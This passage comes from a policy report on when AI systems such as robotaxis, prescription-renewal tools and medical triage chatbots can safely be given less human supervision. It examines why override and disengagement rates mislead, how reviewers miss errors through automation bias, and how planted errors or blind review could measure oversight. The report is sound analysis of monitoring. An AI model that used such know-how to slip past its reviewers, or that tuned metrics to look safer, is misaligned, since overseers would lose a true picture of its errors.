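Insurers have long dealt with a similar problem by blending a customer's own record with the average for a larger group. Jang did this for Waymo's crash reports in four cities. Phoenix's own record, which covers 47 million miles, gets a weight of 46%, while Austin's, which covers 7 million, gets 12%. Blending lowers Austin's estimated rate from 10.2 reports per million miles to 6.1.

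The forecast for a city where Waymo has no record is very uncertain. Jang's 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.05 to 11.3 reports per million miles. Jang also tried giving more weight to similar cities, so that a forecast for Boston would depend mainly on San Francisco. With only four cities, this did not clearly predict crash rates better than treating all cities alike. Simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to tell a good measure of similarity from a cruder one. Relying on the record from a similar city is plausible, but so far there is little evidence of how well it works.

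Outsiders know even less about the effect of updates. Jang's 648 crash reports list only three software versions, and about 99% of them list the same one. Waymo updated its whole fleet during that period to fix the school bus fault, so the public version labels are too coarse to show whether an update changed the crash rate.

### How the FDA handles updates

A company normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. It can get specific changes authorised in advance by submitting an optional predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects.

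In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, officials said a company can release an update without another review if the update is in its plan and meets the plan's performance criteria. If the update fails those criteria or is not in the plan, the company has to work out whether it needs new authorisation, and it usually does.

The plan applies only to the version the FDA authorised with it. If the company makes another significant change, it has to submit the device again and re-establish the plan. If another company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare its device with the version from before any planned changes. This prevents a series of small, unreviewed changes from lowering the standard.

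These plans are useful mainly because the company sets the pass mark before it sees the results. A company that rents a language model can't predict what its supplier will change, but it could specify which tests any replacement must pass. The plan is only as good as those tests, and it covers changes to the device, not to the setting where it is used. A hospital with very different patients can generally start using the same device without a new FDA review.

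### How driving regulators handle updates and new cities

California does almost the reverse. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit, including new areas, new hours, a new vehicle model and the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog. A software update is not on the list unless it brings one of those changes. A company could therefore retrain its driving software thoroughly and use it on the same streets under the same permit.

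Requiring approval for every update could delay the repair of a known fault in cars already on the road. The rules require companies to commit to updates that are necessary for safety. But an update can fail to fix a fault, as some of Waymo's did, or introduce a new one. California could borrow from the FDA by requiring each safety case to specify the tests that every release must pass.

The 25,000 test miles that California requires for a new city provide little statistical evidence. Even if nobody is hurt, they rule out only injury-crash rates above about 120 per million miles, roughly 30 times the human rate in Waymo's benchmark. The miles can reveal obvious problems, such as confusing junctions, but the company has to rely mostly on evidence from elsewhere.

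Under California's rules, a heavy-truck company that wants to amend its permit needs 250,000 test miles. Up to 200,000 of them can come from other states if the company submits the same reports that California requires for local testing. Each out-of-state mile up to that cap counts in full, which is simpler than calculating a discount but doesn't account for how closely the other state's roads resemble California's.

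Federal rules are less developed. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that NHTSA began work in March on performance requirements for automated driving. The agency has also withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

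Some vehicles, such as those without a steering wheel, need an exemption from ordinary safety standards. NHTSA used to fix the terms of an exemption for the life of the vehicle. It can now revise the operating terms as the technology changes or safety problems arise, so a small, slow service can grow in steps. NHTSA could use these terms to make each expansion depend on evidence if it specified what evidence was required.

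### A renewal tool that escalates less often

Suppose a prescription renewal tool receives 1,000 requests, approves 700 and escalates 300 to a doctor. Doctors agree with 99% of the approvals, so the tool meets the required agreement rate of 98%. The company then tunes it to escalate less often, as Doctronic has said it could do with its own system. The tool now approves 150 of the requests it would previously have escalated.

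| Requests | Approvals | Doctors would agree | Doctors would object | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved before tuning | 700 | 693 | 7 | 99% |
| Approved only after tuning | 150 | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| All approvals after tuning | 850 | 828 | 22 | 97.4% |

The number of approvals rises by about a fifth, but the number that doctors would object to triples. The tool would now fail the gate it passed with the old settings. The 99% figure is still correct for those settings, but it no longer describes the tool patients are using.

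Routine sampling might not reveal the problem quickly. If doctors now review only 5% of approvals, they will see seven or eight of the 150 new ones, and there is about a 45% chance that none of those will be objectionable.

A better approach would be to run the old and new settings on the same cases and send a doctor every case that only the new settings approve. The old evidence still applies to the other 700 approvals, because the tuning doesn't change how the tool handles them. Doctors would then review 150 cases instead of 850. This approach is much less reliable if the company replaces the underlying language model, since the new model may reach the same decision after asking different questions.

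### Stored cases and silent running

The company could have found the problem before releasing the update by running the new settings on stored cases, a test known as replay. Doctors had already reviewed the 300 escalated requests and recorded which ones they would have renewed, so replay would have revealed the 15 objectionable approvals at almost no cost. Like an exam, replay can also include rare emergencies and be repeated after every update.

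Replay works well for testing a changed threshold but less well for a changed conversation. If the new version asks a patient about dizziness and the old one didn't, there is no stored answer. Any mistakes the original doctors made also remain in the answer key. And if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same cases, a good score may show only that they have fitted it to those cases. The FDA's 2024 guidance, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces, recommended test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. A company should also keep some cases hidden from its developers and replace them regularly.

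In silent running, the new version processes current cases while clinicians make the decisions without seeing its output. This can reveal problems that old cases miss, such as errors caused by a new drug or a change in the format of health records. It is slower than replay because the company has to wait for new patients, perhaps thousands if it wants to rule out a rare error.

Silent running can't show how people will respond to the tool. Doctors who never see its advice can't come to trust it too much, and patients can't learn which answers get them a quick renewal. Silent running also works better for a tool that reads records than for one that interviews patients, because a patient who talks only to a doctor never answers the tool's questions. To test a new interviewing tool, the company has to let it talk to patients while a doctor approves every decision, which is effectively a return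 to the first stage of supervision.

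## Whether override rates measure safety

An AI system does not necessarily need less supervision just because its human supervisors override it less often over time.

Overrides are useful evidence because they are far more common than injuries, and each one shows engineers when a trained person thought the system was getting something wrong, so they know where to look for the fault. Zhao and colleagues agree that many takeovers by safety drivers are near misses and that studying them can prevent accidents. They object only to treating the takeover rate as a measure of safety.

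### What an override rate contains

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides needlessly. Then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The company sees only the total. The table shows four invented services.

| Service | Errors (e) | Share caught (d) | Needless overrides (f) | Override rate | Errors that get past the reviewer | Errors once the reviewer leaves |
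|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 45% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4% |
| D | 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

A and B make the same number of errors, and B has fewer overrides only because its reviewers miss more of them. C has the same override rate as A, but its reviewers miss eleven times as many errors. D has the best system but the highest override rate. A regulator that relied on override rates would reduce supervision of B first and D last.

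Removing the reviewers from A would raise its uncorrected errors from 0.2% to 2%. The errors that reviewers now correct would get through if they were removed, so a high rate of justified overrides is a good reason to keep them. A low rate is a much weaker reason to remove them, because they may be missing errors. Agreement rates like Utah's have the same weakness, since they are 100% minus the override rate.

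The share of errors caught may also fall because the system improves. Suppose the error rate drops from 2% to 0.5%, and reviewers who now rarely see an error catch 40% of them instead of 90%. Overrides fall from 1.8% to 0.2%, but the errors that get past the reviewers rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. Patients are slightly worse off, even though the software makes a quarter as many mistakes. Zhao and colleagues think better driving software probably makes safety drivers pay less attention and become slower to believe that they need to step in.

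### How supervisors miss errors

People find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. The human factors site Visual Expert cites research in which monitoring a highly automated car, even for fairly short sessions, made people less vigilant and slower to respond.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that the driver's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that an alert driver would have had two to four seconds to notice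 and avoid Herzberg.

A driver who is looking at a phone doesn't take over, so her inattention could only have lowered the car's override rate. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert calls that division of blame surprising, given how predictably attention lapses. Either way, a regulator can't assume that a driver in the seat is watching the road.

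Doctors usually have more than four seconds to respond, but they also miss errors when software suggests the wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

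| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the last column as a rough estimate of *d*, a system that is wrong 2% of the time would have an override rate of 0.9% with very experienced reviewers and 0.4% with inexperienced ones. A company could therefore halve its override rate by hiring cheaper, less experienced reviewers. These figures don't apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. Real errors would probably be rarer, which might make reviewers even more trusting.

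Other studies have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped a great deal and wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without AI. It also reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often.

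Explanations from a model don't reliably protect physicians from being misled by its biased answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians before and after they saw a language model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than their first, or worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 6,000.

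### When the override is the mistake

Reviewers can also reject good advice. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings, often because they are irrelevant to the patient. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 warnings, of which 20 matter, and dismisses 950. Her override rate is 95% whether the 50 she accepts include all 20 because she filters the warnings very well, or only one because she dismisses warnings out of habit.

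*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial which suggests that doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors presumably rejected correct suggestions, though others may have asked poor questions and never received any. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of the same model found a modest benefit on patient care tasks.

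An override can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. A company that counts every override as a corrected error will therefore overstate how often its system fails and how much its reviewers help.

### California's disengagement reports

California has the longest public record of overrides. From 2014, the state required companies testing automated cars to report each year how often a technical failure or safety concern ended automated driving. The state called these events disengagements. The reports it published in February 2026 cover more than 9 million test miles.

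California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although news stories often used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement. One company might test in a quiet suburb and another in central San Francisco. Even on the same streets with the same software, a company that tells drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait until a collision looks likely.

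It was also unclear which takeovers counted. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered detected failures and cases in which safe operation "requires" a takeover, so companies had to judge whether each takeover had been necessary. Yet California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies probably applied the rule inconsistently too, since the regulator's own description differs from the rule's text.

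The reports also left out simulation, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit. They therefore did not cover a company's commercial driving, which affected the most people.

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Zhao and colleagues fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. These models estimate how quickly failures are becoming less frequent and project the trend forward. They checked each model's forecasts against the disengagements that followed, then used the errors to correct later forecasts. They concluded that the method could help a company plan its road tests, but not decide whether its cars were safe.

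A downward trend in disengagements doesn't mean every update is an improvement. Suppose disengagements fall from 8 to 4 to 2 per 10,000 miles over three versions, and a model forecasts 1 for the fourth. If the fourth version actually has 6, the company will find out within a few thousand miles. But if the update doubles the rate of a failure that kills someone once every 50 million miles, disengagements could keep falling for years. The forecast is least reliable just after an update is made, when the company has to decide whether to release it.

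Publishing the rate can also tempt a company to lower it without making the car safer, for instance by discouraging drivers from taking over. A single disengagement can also be very dangerous, which the count doesn't show. In October 2021 a rounding error caused the software in a Pony.ai test car to shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

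In April 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with other data, though the state's DMV is phasing in some provisions. The DMV explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report takeovers in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph).

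Hard braking is a better measure in one respect, because a sensor can record it without anyone's judgment. But it misses incidents on slower streets, where cars often meet pedestrians, and cases where a car should have braked and didn't. The system failure category is open to interpretation. If a safety driver stops a car from passing a school bus, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned because the software worked as designed. California was right to stop publishing a misleading rate, but it could have kept descriptions of precautionary takeovers, some of which were probably near misses.

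### Remote assistance

A car without a safety driver can still get help from remote staff. When it encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it can send them a request. They might answer a question about what its cameras show or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software still controls the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars. They respond to requests and don't continuously monitor the cars. Some companies allow more direct control. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had not used it outside training as of February.

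US Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their cars get remote help, and all seven refused to say. The published replies, which begin with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), give some of their reasons. May Mobility argues that companies measure these sessions differently, so the figures could mislead. Waymo considers the raw number of requests immaterial because its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. These are fair objections to ranking companies by these figures, but Waymo could meet its own objection by publishing how often an answer changed what the car did.

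The main public figure for remote assistance comes from Cruise. In 2023 its chief executive said its cars used remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and the company later specified one session every four to five miles, Gizmodo reports. Waymo's rate could be much lower, but its staffing isn't enough to tell. Its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that a remote worker is on duty. At Cruise's rate, each worker would get 68 to 85 requests an hour, which would be possible if most took only seconds.

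A low request rate would also be ambiguous, because the car's software initiates the requests and does not send one when it misinterprets a situation with high confidence.

Remote staff can introduce errors as well. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence, as Waymo's staff in the Philippines may, but that is less likely because the worker was in Michigan. The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software did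 not ignore the worker's answer.

Waymo's crash record therefore reflects both its software and its remote staff. This doesn't weaken the comparison with human drivers, since passengers and pedestrians encounter both. But Waymo's past record would be less applicable if it gave each remote worker twice as many cars or moved to a city with poor mobile coverage, even if the software stayed the same. California's new reports cover cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, but don't count those that got moving again after remote advice.

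### How to repair the measure

The most direct way to estimate *d* is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A renewal service could add fictitious patients to the review queue, some with a dangerous drug interaction that the system appears to have missed. It could block their prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy.

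Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and make 120 justified overrides in 10,000 real cases, or 1.2%. Dividing 1.2% by 0.6 gives an estimated error rate of 2%. Reviewers therefore miss errors in about 0.8% of cases, and removing the reviewers would raise that to 2%. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate *d* could be from about 45% to 74%, so the error rate could be roughly 1.6% to 2.7%. This range is still much more informative than an override rate alone.

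The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert. They also test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Deliberately making a car fail on public roads would be reckless, so companies would have to test safety drivers in simulators or on closed tracks. They could also film drivers at work and measure how often they look away from the road.

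Blind review deals with automation bias more directly. A doctor decides on the renewal before seeing the system's recommendation, and so can't defer to it. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, but a company could do it for a random sample of renewals.

Two blind reviewers can also help estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose they check the same cases separately, and one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer found half of all errors, which makes the total about 100. Together they found 80, so they both missed about 20. The true number is higher if some errors are hard for everyone to find, such as a health problem that the patient never mentioned.

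Evaluators also need to grade each override by the harm it prevented. Suppose safety drivers take over 1,000 times in the first half of a year and 400 times in the second, over the same mileage on the same streets. The override rate has fallen by 60%, but if simulations show that 50 of the earlier takeovers and 80 of the later ones prevented a likely injury, dangerous failures have become 60% more common. In medicine, a panel could judge what would have happened to the patient without the override, preferably without knowing which software version was in use.

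None of this works well if the reviewers have a reason to please the company. Tesla's reply to Markey, published alongside Interiano's, describes random audits in which Tesla team leads check whether remote staff acted correctly. Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. An outside audit is better, but the public also needs to know how often the staff were wrong. In a prescription pilot, the state could charge the company a fee, use it to pay a pool of reviewers, and assign them at random. The state should also choose the planted errors, because the company could pick easy ones.

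## AI triage: the missed cases that nobody follows up

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is when a triage tool rates a case as less urgent than it is, such as telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week. Over-triage is the opposite, such as sending someone with a cold to an emergency department. Over-triage wastes time and money, but a doctor soon sees the patient and notices the error. Under-triage is more dangerous and also harder to count, because the patient may not see anyone who could notice it.

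### Misses per emergency and per contact

Suppose 10,000 people contact a triage service and 100 of them have an emergency. The tool sends 1,500 people to a hospital or clinic, including 95 of the 100 with an emergency. It tells the other 8,500, including the remaining five with an emergency, to stay at home.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per emergency | 5 / 100 | 5% |
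| Miss rate per contact | 5 / 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Share of people sent home who had no emergency (negative predictive value) | 8,495 / 8,500 | 99.94% |
| Miss rate per emergency if staff follow up only the people sent onward | 0 / 95 | 0% |

The first figure is the one that matters to someone with an emergency. The second and third depend heavily on how many healthy people use the service. A tool that sent everyone home would miss every emergency and still classify 99% of contacts correctly. The last row counts only the 95 emergencies the hospital knows of, all of which the tool flagged. It leaves out the five misses because nobody checked the people at home.

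The choice of denominator matters a lot in practice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of the high-risk ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. The company Hippocratic AI reports a "clinical safety score" of 99.9% over more than 10 million patient calls (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*). That score can't substitute for a miss rate per emergency, because a tool that missed ten of the 100 emergencies in the example above would also handle 99.9% of contacts safely.

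Evidence from real patients is scarce. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found only four prospective studies of AI triage in ordinary primary care. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and none used machine learning, including language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently. The lowest rate included only missed urgent cases that could have caused harm, as a share of all 581 patients in that study. The highest included any advice less urgent than a nurse's.

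Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the four studies and got an under-triage rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 92%. In one study, researchers compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of 4,456 users. None of the four studies assessed adverse events or followed patients over the long term.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They submitted each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played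 down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance.

In each of its 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians had decided which letters were acceptable. Where only D was acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent letter in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

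Those 64 answers came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The team tested four textbook emergencies separately, and these are not included in the 52%.

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
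| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Including the textbook cases would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because 16 versions of one asthma case are closer to one test than to 16. The study is better evidence of a specific fault. In its explanations of the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of trouble, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It seems to have recognised emergencies with classic signs more reliably than those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

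ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be suicidal, but it did so in only four of 14 relevant cases. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Normal blood tests don't lower the risk of suicide, so this difference is a fault.

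Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The counts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement only weakly support this claim. The banner appeared in 17% of answers to patients who had identified a method and 20% of answers to those who hadn't. The alerts were erratic, but it is hard to conclude more from seven scenarios.

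### How much the answer format matters

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues in Australia made a more detailed version of this objection in March 2026, in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, and have since revised it substantially. They point out that the test resembled an exam. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

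In the first experiment, the researchers gave five other models 17 newly written scenarios. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the 25 letter answers and all 25 free answers. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. The March version of the paper concluded that the format, rather than the models' ability, drove the failure.

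The second experiment complicated that conclusion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 original cases, without the 16 variations, in four formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
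| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

In the revised paper, free text made the emergency results worse, and the paper withdraws its general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures. But "under-triage" in free text was often milder than the term suggests, because the models typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two of the six models, acting as judges, then had to match this advice to one of the lettered options, and they chose "within 24–48 hours".

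The reply shows that the same six models can score anywhere from 17% to 50% on the same four cases, so the 52% is not a stable property of chatbots. It doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which the team could not test because it was not available in Australia. The asthma case without test results also remained a problem in every format, and the models recommended the emergency department in only 7 of 42 answers. The models may all underestimate the danger in this case, or the physicians who set the answer may have been too strict. A physician who audited answers for the reply thought that the asthma patient did not clearly need the emergency department. Settling this would take data on what happens to asthma patients who are not told to go to the emergency department, which another written test can't provide.

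### Newer models and real users

Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists GPT-5 mini, a small model, as the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time. Mount Sinai says the team plans to test updated versions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that the newer GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. Physicians judged that its answers missed fewer warning signs than answers written by other physicians. That is encouraging, but the announcement gives no miss rate for emergencies. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. If one in 1,000 of them had an emergency, each percentage point in the miss rate would affect about 2,300 people a week.

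Independent tests of other recent models have found miss rates lower than 52%, though with different cases. In the respiratory study, ChatGPT-5.5 had 4 misses in 50 (8%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), and that 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency.

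Each message in that test contained every fact the chatbot needed, but real users often leave facts out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what they would do. Three older models, working alone from the full scenario, chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted those models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or their own judgment. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

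Newer models may be better at prompting patients for missing information. Still, a miss rate from written cases measures only the model's performance, and a patient's safety also depends on what they type and whether they follow the advice.

### A doctor watching every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's conversational system AMIE in a more realistic setting, with patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient had a text chat with AMIE, which asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and had to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient or could lead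 to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

No physician had to stop any of the 100 completed chats. Physicians did speak to patients on three occasions: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. A regulator should count the first two as near misses, or at least read the transcripts, because nobody would have added that advice without the physician.

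AMIE's clean record does not show whether it would miss emergencies. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. This screening was sensible for a first study, but it meant that AMIE was tested on few, if any, of the cases in which a triage tool is most likely to do serious harm. Two patients with excluded problems, one related to mental health and one to pregnancy, still got through because the reason listed for their appointment was not what they wanted to discuss. A service that screens out difficult cases by asking people why they are calling should expect to miss some too.

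The hundred chats could at best show that the risk of a safety stop was below about 3%, and they covered two versions of the system. After 50 chats, the team switched to a smaller, faster model because AMIE was responding too slowly. The 50 chats with each version can show only that its risk was below about 6%.

The follow-up was much better than in most triage studies. Every patient had an appointment with a clinician anyway, and three doctors reviewed the medical records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases. The researchers also checked the records of the two patients who missed their appointments and found that neither had come to harm. This follow-up was possible because AMIE sent nobody home. When a tool turns patients away, they no longer have those appointments, which are the easiest way to find its mistakes.

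### Skin lesions in the NHS

Some hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already use DERM, software from the company Skin Analytics, to assess magnified photographs of skin lesions after a GP has referred a patient for suspected skin cancer. If DERM classes the lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so this could free many appointments.

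Hospitals can use DERM in two stages. In the first, a dermatologist checks the photographs of every patient whom DERM proposes to discharge, and in the second, DERM discharges patients without this check. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* states that the NHS can use such software autonomously if it has the right medical device certification. Skin Analytics' *Helping more people survive skin cancer* confirms that DERM discharges low-risk patients autonomously.

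NICE, which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, has recommended DERM for a three-year period on condition that hospitals collect more evidence (NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*). Much like the American TEMPO pilot, this allows early use with conditions.

Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports that from December 2023 to November 2025, DERM detected 97% of 1,889 melanomas, against a target of 95%, and had a negative predictive value for melanoma of 99.9%. The 3% it missed amounts to about 57 people, though DERM may have flagged some of them for another cancer. The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because melanoma is so rare among these lesions that software which cleared every one would score about 98%.

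For the same reason, comparing negative predictive values between groups of patients can mislead. Skin Analytics' *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection* compares DERM's 99.8% with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. A test that detects 95% of cancers and clears 70% of harmless lesions has a negative predictive value of 99.5% if 6% of lesions are cancer and 98.2% if 20% are. A gap like the one the company reports could therefore arise even if DERM and the dermatologists were equally good.

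Missing follow-up is a bigger problem. NICE's *Committee discussion* describes company data on 85,955 lesions. Only 27,747 of them had been assessed in hospital with a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate its sensitivity. A cancer that DERM cleared and no dermatologist saw would not be in the calculation. The published sensitivity is about right if most of the other lesions were harmless.

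An earlier evaluation, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, relied partly on patients coming back to reveal missed cancers. None of the people DERM had discharged had returned with a skin cancer, which the paper describes as a "service sensitivity" of 100% to date. However, someone just told that a mole is harmless may wait a long time before asking again, or may go to a different hospital. In a critical commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that the company had also changed the algorithm partway through. In their *Response*, the company's researchers accepted that the criticism about missing patients was partly correct, but argued that it did not substantially undermine the results. They had final outcomes for about 8,500 lesions, including more than 1,100 cancers.

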